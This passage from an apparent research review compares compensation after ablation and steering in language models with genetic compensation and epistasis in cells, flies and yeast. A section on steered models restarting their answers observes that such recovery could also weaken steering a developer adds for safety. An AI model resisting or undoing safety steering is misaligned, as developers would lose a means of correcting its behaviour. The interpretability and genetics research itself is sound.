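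Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later units contribute at each dose. A unit here is a neuron or another fixed direction in which a layer writes to the residual stream. With the core held at dose λ, they replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they held the core at the mirror-image value. If the margin fell, the unit had been supporting the right verdict, and if it rose, the unit had been opposing it. The size of the fall is the unit's contribution E, which approximately followed

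E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on the core's dose. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit, and with what sign. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a positive slope relays and units with a negative slope counterweights.

A neuron in layer 38 of Gemma, which promotes the word "wrong", is a counterweight. Its contribution, summed over the true and false statements, was −2.1 logits with the core intact (λ = 1) and +1.1 with the core reversed (λ = −1). The line through these points is E = −0.5 − 1.6λ. Removing the core's signal (λ = 0) therefore raises the neuron's contribution to −0.5, and the margin regains 1.6 logits, although the neuron still follows the same rule. Someone who compared only the runs with and without the ablation would wrongly conclude that the neuron had begun to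 compensate for the missing core.

The researchers chose the later units from the weights alone, before running any doses, by looking for units that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The core could influence 81 of them. The researchers fitted a line for each of the 81 using doses of 1, 0 and −1, and found a slope reliably different from zero for 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They then tested the lines on doses of ½ and −½, which they had kept out of the fit. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at these doses, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of the unit's range.

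This is good evidence that the units respond gradually. It is weaker evidence for an exactly straight line because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, the new doses lay between the fitted ones, where other smooth curves could also fit. Also, at dose λ, the core's values on the two statements differ by λ times their natural difference, so any unit that responds smoothly will give roughly a line when λ is small. The line still fits when λ reaches 1 or −1, which is more informative.

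### Where the law stops

Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, which cover the core's natural values on each pair of statements. Beyond full reversal, the units' responses level off. Steering often pushes activations outside their natural range, where the law may not apply.

Ahmad and colleagues moved Gemma's core from its normal value to the partner's value, then three more steps of the same size in the same direction. The first step lowered the margin on true statements by 2.85 logits and the fourth by only 0.54, so extrapolating from the first step would overestimate the fourth step's effect about fivefold. The researchers think the effect shrank because the counterweights increasingly supported the right verdict. In Llama, where the counterweights were weakest, the effect did not shrink.

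An experiment with damaged prompts also links recovery to a nearly linear response. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelt words in questions to five language models, which sometimes still answered correctly. They then moved the model's state in steps from its value on the clean prompt towards that on the damaged one. A quarter of the way along, a linear approximation predicted the answer's logit well whether or not the model had recovered. Over the full distance, the approximation's error was about eight times as large when the model had failed to recover as when it had recovered. Garg and Beck also trained small transformers only on undamaged number sequences, and these could often continue damaged ones. Recovery can therefore arise without training for it, although damaging a prompt differs from intervening inside the network.

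### Whether ablation only releases what was there

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition exists before any ablation, and that ablation only releases it. Their strongest evidence is that many of the counterweights reduce the margin in the untouched model. Counterweights also behave similarly in the base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. When they disturbed the verdict in two other ways, 15 of 31 units came to support the right answer every time. The slopes also tended to be steeper for units whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output, but this alignment predicted the units' contributions in the untouched model about as well as it predicted the slopes.

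The conclusion is convincing for these units, but they are limited evidence about self-repair in general. The experiments with the four models cover one task with a one-word answer, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects how the researchers chose the units. The counterweights restored only 6 to 11% of the lost margin in the assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and 11 to 27% in the base versions. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% compensation, but they ablated whole layers and counted the effect of every later layer. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contributions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, compared with roughly 30% in Rushing and Nanda's work. This may be because swapping one natural value for another need not shorten the state the way removing a head does.

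On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with the finding that backup heads contribute almost nothing until the ablation, because a backup that the core suppresses also counts as a counterweight. For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 0. The law excludes only a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold. "Opposition" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since a unit with a negative slope need not oppose the answer in the untouched model.

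It is also unclear whether known doses would remove the noise Rushing and Nanda found. Ordinary text does not come in matched pairs, so there is no obvious way to calculate the dose.

Fixed, linear compensation does little harm to steering. It cancels the same proportion of the steering vector's effect each time, and any measurement of the vector's effect already includes the cancellation. Compensation becomes a problem if its strength depends on the prompt, or if steering is so strong that the response is no longer linear.

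### Genes that hold other genes down

Cells also compensate for lost genes. The ribosome makes a cell's proteins, yet mice that lack the ribosomal gene Rpl22 still make proteins normally. The review *Genetic compensation* attributes this to increased activity of a related gene, Rpl22l1, which the Rpl22 protein normally inhibits. In terms of the dose law, Rpl22l1 has a negative slope. Similarly, in several human and mouse cell lines, losing the gene for either of the enzymes HDAC-1 and HDAC-2 raises the other.

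Geneticists can test for such a feedback loop with a knockdown, which reduces a gene's product without altering the gene. If the loss of the protein triggers compensation, a knockdown should trigger it too, as it does for the two HDAC enzymes.

Rpl22 and Rpl22l1 descend from one ancestral gene. Duplicate genes like these are a common explanation for knockouts with no phenotype, as are backup pathways that reach the same result by a different route. Tautz and colleagues accept that redundancy explains some cases, but they think a model with many contributing genes fits some of the evidence better. They also ask how a backup survives if natural populations seldom need it. A network's robustness to ablation raises the same question. Copy suppression suggests that, in both fields, the part that compensates may have another use.

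Hsp90, a chaperone (a protein that helps other proteins fold), has a much broader effect. Goldstein and Ehrenreich cite experiments in fruit flies, thale cress and yeast in which disturbing Hsp90 changed traits substantially, in ways that depended on the genetic background. The usual interpretation is that Hsp90 acts as a buffer. While it works, slightly altered proteins still fold well enough that many genetic variants have no visible effect, and when it fails the effects appear. However, Goldstein and Ehrenreich also cite one of the yeast studies as a case where the relation between genes and traits changed but the total variation did not. If Hsp90 only hid variation, disturbing it should have increased the total.

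Rpl22l1 offsets the loss of one gene, but Hsp90 seems to even out differences between whole genetic backgrounds. A laboratory that tested a mutation only in strains with working Hsp90 could therefore underestimate how much the mutation's effect depends on the strain.

### Restarts while a steered model is writing

Components that counteract steering act while the model computes a single token. In a longer answer, the model also processes the text it has already generated, which gives it another way to recover.

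In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering every generated token towards an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 out of 100, as scored by another language model. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The steering was still on during the second attempt, which scored 75 and included a stray mention of Snell's law from optics.

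Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved on its first attempt. Successful restarts were below 1% in each of four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Without steering, the five models never restarted in 7,892 answers. Vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a rate of 3.6% in the large model, so the effect does not depend on sparse autoencoders. The study included only one large model, so size, architecture or training could explain the difference. McKenzie and colleagues also chose the large model's steering layer partly because recoveries there were easier to interpret.

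Reading off-topic text is enough to make the model restart its answer, and it does not need to detect anything unusual in its activations. The researchers tested this by taking the off-topic openings of steered answers and having the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In matched runs with steering, it restarted in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Steering therefore makes a successful restart less likely.

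A second control tested why the model, still being steered, stayed on topic after restarting. Steered text with nothing before it scored 8.7 on a separate relevance scale. Steered text that followed an on-topic passage as long as the corrected part of the answer scored 30.4, and the text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore explains roughly half of the improvement. The words of the correction or other internal mechanisms may explain some of the rest. Selection could also inflate the difference, because the researchers took the 447 corrections from answers that had improved but did not select the comparison continuations this way.

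The researchers also found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Ablating them lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. Only about half of the 26 were more active on off-topic text, so they are not all off-topic detectors.

The 3.8% figure counts only recoveries that the model announces, for example with "wait, that's not right", and leaves out those where it drifts back to the subject without comment. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second automatic judge to catch these silent recoveries, but it confused them with answers that had never left the subject and with answers in other languages. A human reader gave an average of 3.3 to the answers that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, so the researchers did not use the judge's scores. The true recovery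 rate is therefore probably higher than 3.8%, by an unknown amount, and the smaller models may also have silent recoveries that were not counted.

The prompt strongly affects how often the model restarts. When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic, restarts in the large model rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Such an instruction could protect a model against hostile steering, but it could also weaken steering a developer added for safety. The results may not carry over to safety steering, because the experiment favoured features for concrete subjects unrelated to the question. A vector that makes a model more flattering, for example, leaves it on the subject, so the text may contain nothing to cause a restart.

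### A response to the damaged gene

Cells can also begin to compensate after a gene is damaged. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA. Some mutations make this RNA defective, and the cell breaks it down. In transcriptional adaptation, this breakdown makes related genes more active. The defective RNA triggers this response, whereas Rpl22l1 responds to the absence of a protein.

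Compensation can make a permanent mutation less harmful than a temporary reduction in a gene's product. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* describes zebrafish that had no obvious defects despite a mutation in egfl7, a gene active in blood vessels. When researchers instead reduced the gene's product with a morpholino, a short synthetic molecule that binds to RNA, the fish developed severely malformed vessels. Genes of the Emilin family, which may be able to compensate for egfl7, were more active only in the mutants. This difference in gene activity is better evidence for compensation than the difference in defects, since a morpholino can cause defects itself. The muscle gene actc1b showed the same pattern, with mild defects in mutants and severe ones when its product was reduced.

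A gene can compensate for a damaged one even if the two normally work in different tissues. *Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* examined two related worm genes, act-5 and act-3, which are active mainly in different tissues. In worms with a damaged act-5, the control region of act-3 became active in the intestine, where act-5 usually works, and the worms looked normal as long as this response was intact. The response does not always help. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* found that related genes could become either more or less active, depending on the mutation.

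A geneticist may thus get different results from a mutation and a knockdown of the same gene, much as zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results for the same part of a network. The reasons differ, because a cell can recognise defective RNA, whereas a later layer receives only the altered values, with nothing to mark them as altered. Extreme values can still have side effects, which is why Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation. The restarts of Llama 3.3 70B resemble a cell's response more closely, since they begin after the intervention and depend on its results, but they occur through the generated text and end when the answer does.

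### Recovery over generations

Yeast that grows badly after a knockout may recover through mutations in other genes. Tautz and colleagues cite an experiment in which about two-thirds of 180 such genotypes returned to nearly normal fitness. In *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* (2014), Szamecz, Boross and colleagues report that this recovery can have harmful side effects in new environments.

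Compensation also changes how the cells respond to further knockouts. Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, studied a strain in which the loss of some genes had compensated for a defect in cell polarity, the process that gives a cell its direction of growth. The strain had recovered the lost function, but its genetic background was now different. When they disrupted genes throughout its genome, they found widespread changes in which disruptions it could tolerate, including in processes with no clear link to polarity.

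But recovery is not guaranteed. In *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories*, Klim, Zielenkiewicz and colleagues (2021) grew yeast lacking either COG7 or NUP133, two genes with unusually many known interactions, for about 200 generations. They found no obvious compensation among the genes that work most closely with the missing one. They also grew strains with a raised mutation rate for about 350 generations. Across all the strains, including controls, mutations had probably inactivated eight genes. A published map of gene interactions predicted that only one of these losses would help, while five would make no difference and two would do harm.

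An experiment on two genes in one constant medium does not outweigh one on 180 genotypes, and some of the knockouts had little to recover because they had grown almost normally from the start. The result is more informative about the map than about recovery. *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact* compared the same map with earlier, larger evolution experiments and found that most of the gene losses in them were neutral according to the map, even though these losses were so frequent that many had probably helped the cells. Yeast often recovers from a knockout, but measured interactions between pairs of genes are a poor guide to which mutations will cause the recovery.

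A network with fixed weights cannot recover in this way. Every steered run starts from the same weights, so any compensation must come from existing units or from the text of the current answer. Only further training changes the weights. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that correct themselves after a bad start. The fine-tuned model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. They did not steer the model during this training. To match the yeast experiments, they would have to steer it while training, so that the weights could adjust to offset the steering, and they have left that test for later work.

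## Several interventions at once

When a network works normally without some part, removing a second part as well can show whether the first was idle or had a backup. If one part backs up the other, removing both does damage that removing either alone does not, and even ablating every part one at a time would not reveal this damage. Combinations matter for steering too, because a developer who wants a model to be both cautious and concise will probably add two separately tested vectors.

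### Two rows that are harmless alone

The clearest example comes from DNABERT-2, a model that predicts hidden stretches of DNA and was part of the 22-model census. Tzanakakis and colleagues chose ten of its rows with unusually large outputs and removed them in various combinations while the model processed 256 stretches of the human genome. Removing one particular row in layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing another in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Removing both raised it by 2.0400, which is 72 times the sum of the separate effects. The epistasis, the joint effect minus the two separate ones, is

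2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = 2.0118

When the researchers halved the two rows instead of removing them, the epistasis was only 0.0528. In the second-order expansion, the interaction is proportional to the product of the two strengths, so halving both should leave a quarter of it, about 0.50, which is roughly ten times the measured value. The model apparently keeps working when both rows are partly lost and then fails abruptly, so a cautious trial at half strength would have led to a serious underestimate of the danger of the full intervention.

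Interactions also mattered among the other rows. The researchers fitted formulas to the effects of some combinations and used them to predict the effects of others. A formula with one term per row explained 58% of the variance in the effects of the new combinations, and adding a term for each of the 45 pairs raised this to 79%. At half strength the figures were 52% and 89%. The largest pair term was for the same two rows in layer 9, although the researchers did not fit the formula to data from removing just those two.

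In SmolLM2 1.7B, pairs of rows from a single layer interacted in both directions. The table gives the increase in loss as a percentage of the normal loss.

| Rows removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Epistasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

So removing row 749 undoes almost all the damage from removing row 161. A bug in restoring the weights between tests could produce the same pattern, so Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with independently written code and got the same values. They do not know why the damage disappears. The two rows are the most closely aligned pair among the 200 largest in the layer, so the simplest explanation, that they point in opposite directions and normally cancel, does not fit. These single cases show that neither the model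 nor the layer determines the sign of an interaction, but they are too few to estimate how common such pairs are.

### Redundancy with and without a backup

The result was very different in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of single cells, where joint effects were usually smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated sparse autoencoder features in groups and measured the effect on features in a later layer. In earlier work on 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was typically 0.74 times the sum. For triplets the ratio fell to 0.59. Of 5,000 affected later features, 94.1% changed by less than the sum and only seven changed by more.

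Kendiukhov attributes this to redundancy, which could also explain the opposite result in DNABERT-2. Suppose a signal can reach the output by several routes, and the network uses the strongest one still intact. If A and B are separate routes of strength 1, removing either one has no effect, but removing both reduces the output signal by 1. Now suppose A and B are links in the same route of strength 1, and C is a backup route of strength 0.7. Removing A, B or both reduces the signal by 0.3, because C takes over, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. The joint effect is larger than the sum when removing both leaves no backup, and smaller when a backup remains.

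However, a ratio below 1 is weak evidence for a backup. If C did not exist, removing A, B or both would have the same effect of 1, and the ratio would again be one half. Features from the same pathway could easily be links in one chain, so the ratios are not enough to establish "massive redundancy". If three features have equal separate effects of 1, the two ratios imply a joint effect of 1.48 for a pair and 1.77 for a triplet. The third feature therefore still adds about 0.3 once two are gone, whereas Kendiukhov concludes that it adds almost nothing.

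Testing every pair can still miss components that have several backups. In *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, Towlson and Barabási (2019) used the worm's wiring diagram to calculate whether its touch-sensing neurons could still control each muscle after other neurons were removed. Among 38,781 possible pairs, they found 57 in which removing either neuron alone had no effect but removing both reduced control. Among 3,580,779 triples, they found 46 that reduced control only when all three neurons were removed. In one group, six neurons are the only connection to four muscles. Controlling four muscles independently takes four separate signals, so removing any one or two of the six neurons has no effect, but removing any three reduces control.

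These are predictions from a diagram, but in older experiments that Towlson and Barabási cite, worms could still move backwards after researchers destroyed either of two classes of neurons, but not after they destroyed both.

### Synthetic lethality

Geneticists call a pair of mutations synthetic lethal if a cell survives either one alone but dies from both together. Yeast can lose any one of more than 80% of its genes and survive, according to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*, so many such pairs are possible. If a tumour has already lost one gene of a pair, a drug that blocks the other may kill the tumour and spare healthy cells.

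Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, tested most of the possible pairs in yeast. They built more than 23 million double mutants from 5,416 genes and compared the growth of each with what the two single mutants predicted. For essential genes, they used temperature-sensitive versions that still worked partly. About 550,000 double mutants grew worse than expected, which geneticists call a negative interaction, and about 350,000 grew better. (The signs are the reverse of those for a network's loss, where extra damage counts as positive.)

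Together these interactions make up about 4% of the double mutants, so for most pairs of yeast genes, the effects of the separate mutations predict their joint effect on growth to within the accuracy of the experiment. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as other genes, and negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions. Costanzo and colleagues therefore expect that other information about what genes do could help predict their interactions.

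Two genes can interact one way in their effect on growth and another way in their effect on a different output. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes work by van Wageningen and colleagues, who deleted genes for signalling enzymes in yeast, singly and in combination, and recorded the activity of the other genes. The most common result was "mixed epistasis", in which the same two deletions interacted differently in their effects on different sets of genes. Similarly, the effects of two steering vectors could add up for tone but interfere for accuracy.

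There is less evidence on combinations of three. According to Towlson and Barabási's summary of the yeast studies, three-gene interactions are weaker than two-gene ones and connect more distant processes. Chitra and colleagues showed that the sign of some published three-gene interactions also depends on the formula used to calculate it.

### Interactions that change with the strain

A map of interactions made in one strain may not hold in another. Chari and Dworkin (2013), in *The Conditional Nature of Genetic Interactions*, tested this in fruit flies with a mutation in the gene scalloped, which shrinks the wings. They had bred the mutation into two laboratory strains, Samarkand and Oregon-R. They crossed both with flies that carried one of 723 deletions, and found 198 deletions that made the mutant wings larger or smaller. About 74% of these had different effects in the two strains. These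 are the 146 deletions that Goldstein and Ehrenreich count as background effects, and their effects were measured in flies that already carried the scalloped mutation.

Most deletions that affected the strains differently had a strong effect in one and a weak effect or none in the other. A few enlarged the wing in one strain and shrank it in the other. The strains differ partly because the wings of mutant Oregon-R flies are more sensitive in general. Across 44 deletions that Chari and Dworkin measured more precisely, wing size varied about twice as much in Oregon-R as in Samarkand. The effects in the two strains were still correlated (0.66), so the result in one strain helps predict the result in the other.

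Counting the effects in each strain separately can exaggerate the contrast, so Chari and Dworkin also tested directly for a difference between the strains. They got 68% to 79%, depending on how strictly they corrected for the number of tests. A harder problem is that each fly's only copy of the deleted genes comes from its mother's strain, as in the mouse crosses with Cacna1c. Some of the 74% may therefore reflect different versions of those genes rather than a third gene altering the interaction. Chari and Dworkin expect that both explanations apply.

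Interactions between steering vectors should depend on context in the same way, because the curvature H that determines them changes with the model's state. Two vectors that combine well on one set of prompts may therefore interfere with each other on another.

### Adding steering vectors together

The simplest way to steer towards several traits is to add all their vectors to the residual stream. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that arise before any later layer processes the sum. The vectors differ in length, by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, so the longest dominates the sum. They also overlap, as measured by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For conversational tones in the same model, the cosine ranged from −0.45 ("concise" and "expert")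 to 0.46 ("casual" and "empathetic").

Adding two unit vectors with cosine similarity c moves the state by 1 + c along each of them. For "casual" and "empathetic" this is 1.46, or 46% more than intended, and for "concise" and "expert" it is 0.55, or 45% less. If the "expert" vector were 2.8 times as long as the "concise" vector, adding both would move the state by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along "concise", opposite to the intended direction.

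Scaling the vectors to equal length removes the first problem. To remove the overlap, a researcher can subtract from v₂ the part that lies along v₁:

v₂ − (v₂·v₁)v₁, where v₁ has length 1

Once v₂ is made orthogonal to v₁, adding it no longer moves the state along v₁. But the removed overlap may be part of what made v₂ work. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) tried to separate the vectors for agreeableness and openness by making them orthogonal, and the results "dropped significantly".

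Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, uses a rotation instead. It finds a small subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen traits and leaves the rest of the state alone. At each token it checks which traits the state points away from, then turns the part inside the subspace towards a weighted mixture of those traits without changing its length. It can also add a small extra push. The lengths of the original vectors no longer matter, and ORBIT doesn't change tokens that already have the desired traits.

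ORBIT did better than addition in most tests, but its advantage over the unsteered model shrank as the number of traits grew. Ghasemi and colleagues score the result with the geometric mean of the improvements, on a scale from 0 to 10, and make the score negative if any target trait fails to improve. For personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, the score for addition fell from 2.30 with one trait to 0.49 with two and 0.11 with three. For ORBIT it fell from 4.36 to 2.32 and 0.99. With three conversational tones in the same model, ORBIT scored only 0.02. They also applied the rotation at every layer, while addition is usually limited to a few layers because it damages the text. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gain is due to rotation.

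### Tests of combined traits

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 traits, such as sarcasm, optimism and sycophancy. A language model rated each trait from 0 to 100. A pair was constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. It was destructive if both fell by more than 20 points, and dominant if one largely kept its score while the other dropped. Three of the traits were defaults, which the model showed strongly without steering.

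| Type of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| two default traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| one default trait | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| no default trait | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| all 171 pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Steering towards two traits worked for little more than a third of the pairs. No pair with a default trait was destructive, which is unsurprising because the model shows that trait even without its vector. The 40 destructive pairs are harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the highest strength they had tested, so the combined steering was usually stronger than in the single tests. They did not try replacing one vector with a random vector of equal length, which would have shown whether the two traits conflict or the model had been steered too strongly.

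Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several ways of combining vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. On a 100-point scale, traits scored on average 15.7 to 40.1 points lower when two were steered together than when each was steered alone, depending on the model and method. Making the vectors perpendicular gave the smallest drop in Llama 3.1 8B, 15.7 points, but a drop of 28.5 in Qwen2.5 7B. This also made the text less coherent, with scores of 56 out of 100 in Llama and 37 in Qwen, below their minimum target of 75. Averaging vectors of equal length kept the text coherent but lowered the trait scores by 20.1 to 40.1 points. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the intended styles at all.

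Some of this decline comes from dilution. An average of four vectors contains a quarter of each, so every trait gets half the push it gets in an average of two. Subbiah and colleagues think the strength probably needs retuning whenever the number of traits changes. That might recover some of the effect, but then nobody could simply reuse the settings from the single tests.

### Why perpendicular vectors can still interact

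Two perpendicular vectors v and w (wᵀv = 0) can still interact strongly, because their interaction depends on wᵀHv. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are two coordinates of the state that both start at 0. One vector adds 1 to x and the other adds 1 to y. They are perpendicular, and either one alone leaves the unit at 0, but together they raise it to 1. A rotation at the steering layer cannot prevent this, because later layers produce the interaction.

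Even a single vector can affect a trait whose own vector is perpendicular to it, because many directions can influence the same behaviour, as Braun's differently worded prompts showed. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering induced a second, untargeted behaviour. Even with the overlap between the two vectors removed at every layer, the untargeted behaviour still appeared at rates of up to 60, 70 and 80% in three test cases. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports similar cross-talk between vectors for traits such as autonomy and deference, although no two of the vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086.

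Conversely, steering with one vector can have little effect on another vector's trait even when the two vectors are similar. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60, but steering towards "nervous" changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. The angle between two vectors is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how steering with each affects the other's trait.

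Another approach treats the vectors already in use as part of the background. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) fits each new vector to activations that the previous vectors have already shifted. Without this step, the method succeeded significantly less often at steering several traits together. Because each vector is fitted to a particular set of earlier ones, changing an early vector could make the later ones less suitable.

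A researcher can also extract a single vector for the combination. Zai, Wang and colleagues did this for 12 pairs of personality traits in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026). They scaled each joint vector to length 1 and tried to rebuild it as a weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors. The remainder had an average length of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B. In Llama, that is about 14% of the squared length, so the weighted sum captures most of the joint vector. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the rebuilt vectors steer as well as the originals, and the missing part might matter more than its length suggests.

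### The number of combinations

A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs. They have about 167 billion triples. Kendiukhov needed 17.7 hours to ablate 4,065 Geneformer features one at a time, using only 20 cells for each. Ablating all of the roughly 8.3 million pairs of those features would take around four years at the same speed. If interactions also change with the input, as they did between fly strains, one test per pair would not be enough.

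The problem is smaller for ablation on any one token, because removing an inactive feature does nothing. Even 300 active features, more than the average in the autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues, form only about 45,000 pairs. Steering can also turn on inactive features, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

Testing only the parts with large separate effects would miss pairs like the one in DNABERT-2. Tzanakakis and colleagues found that pair because they had selected rows with unusually large outputs. By removing several rows at a time, they estimated all 45 pair terms for their ten rows from fewer than 120 combinations. Judging by yeast, parts with related functions are probably the best place to look first. If only about 4% of feature pairs interacted, as with yeast genes, 10,000 features would still have about two million interacting pairs.

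## Average effects and single cases

Animal breeders and medical geneticists predict many traits by adding up the average effects of single genetic variants. This works well even though genes interact throughout the cell, because a variant's average effect over many individuals can be stable while its effect in each individual varies. Developers who test a steering vector on a few hundred prompts and report the mean effect rely on the same kind of average, but they will use the vector on one prompt at a time, and its effect on each prompt may differ from the mean.

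### Why adding up effects works

In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) reviewed how much of the genetic variance in a population is additive, meaning that a model can reproduce it by giving every allele one fixed effect and summing. The additive part was typically more than half of the genetic variance, and often nearly all of it.

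Some of their evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their variants, and fraternal twins share on average half of the variants that differ between people. If the variants' effects simply add, identical twins should be twice as similar as fraternal twins. Interactions would push the ratio above two, because fraternal twins share both members of an interacting pair only about a quarter of the time. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins.

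A shared home also makes fraternal twins more alike, and this could hide interactions. Hill and colleagues think it unlikely that the two effects would cancel exactly. But *Beneath the surface of the sum* (Gusev, 2026) shows that the estimates for a single trait could still be far off. In one large study of school performance, the correlations were 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. The standard calculation attributes 74% of the variation to additive effects and 12% to the shared environment. A trait with 20% additive effects, 35% interactions and 30% shared environment would give almost the same correlations, 0.85 and 0.49.

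Direct searches for interactions don't have this problem, and they have found very little. Gusev cites a study of about 3.6 million 23andMe customers that found no evidence of interactions among roughly 1,000 common variants associated with height.

### Biological and statistical epistasis

Geneticists use "epistasis" in two senses. Biological epistasis means that the effect of one variant on a trait depends on another variant. Statistical epistasis is the genetic variation in a population that the best-fitting additive model leaves unexplained. *Why epistasis is important for tackling complex human disease genetics* points out that how common the variants are affects the amount of statistical epistasis but not the way the genes act.

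A trait can consist entirely of biological epistasis and still look mostly additive. Suppose a trait equals x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of copies (0, 1 or 2) that a person has of two variants. Neither variant does anything without the other. If both have frequency p, the average number of copies of each is 2p, and the product can be rewritten as

x₁x₂ = 4p² + 2p(x₁ − 2p) + 2p(x₂ − 2p) + (x₁ − 2p)(x₂ − 2p)

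The two middle terms are additive. Each extra copy of the first variant adds 2p on average, because that is the average number of copies of the second. Only the last term is statistical epistasis. Working out the variances gives an additive share of

4p / (1 + 3p)

which is 17% when the variants have a frequency of 5%, and 80% when they have a frequency of 50%. Gusev's simulations of this model gave the same figures. At 5%, about 90% of people have no copy of the second variant, so the first has no effect on them. Its average effect is then a poor description of the few people in whom it does something.

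Common variants can look less additive than rare ones. Hill and colleagues analyse an interaction in which one variant raises the trait in people with two copies of another variant and lowers it in people with none. When both variants have a frequency of 50%, those two groups are equally large, the effects cancel, and the additive share is zero. When both have a frequency of 10%, four people in five have no copy of the other variant, so the effect usually has the same sign, and the additive share is 88%. An additive model does well when the average effect is large compared with how much the effect varies across the backgrounds that occur, and variant frequencies determine how common each background is.

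The average effect therefore has interactions built into it. *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* gives the formula for variant j, leaving out interactions among three or more variants:

η_j = a_j + 2 Σ p_k [aa]_jk

Here a_j is the variant's own effect, [aa]_jk is its interaction with variant k, and p_k is the frequency of variant k. If the frequencies change, the average effect changes too, even though no gene acts differently. *Epistasis Is a Major Determinant of the Additive Genetic Variance in Mimulus* (Monnahan and Kelly, 2015) estimated the effects of all nine genotypes for each of 11 pairs of places in the monkeyflower genome that influence the flowers. Interactions were abundant and the average effects depended strongly on the genetic background, but most of the genetic variance was probably additive.

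Gusev also simulated traits in which every variant acts only through its interactions with every other variant, and these interactions have random signs. Additive models still captured more than 80% of the genetic variance when the variants covered the whole range of frequencies. They captured less than half only when all the variants had frequencies below 20%.

So a large additive share is no evidence that genes act additively. Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, trace the problem to the usual method, which lets the additive terms explain as much as possible and counts only the remainder as interaction. They instead let the interaction terms explain as much as possible first. In simulated traits whose genes acted purely additively, interaction terms built from random pairs of variants explained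 most of the genetic variance. With real data on human height, these terms gave a larger estimate than the additive ones. This doesn't justify concluding that additive effects hardly matter for height, just as a large additive share doesn't justify concluding that interactions hardly matter.

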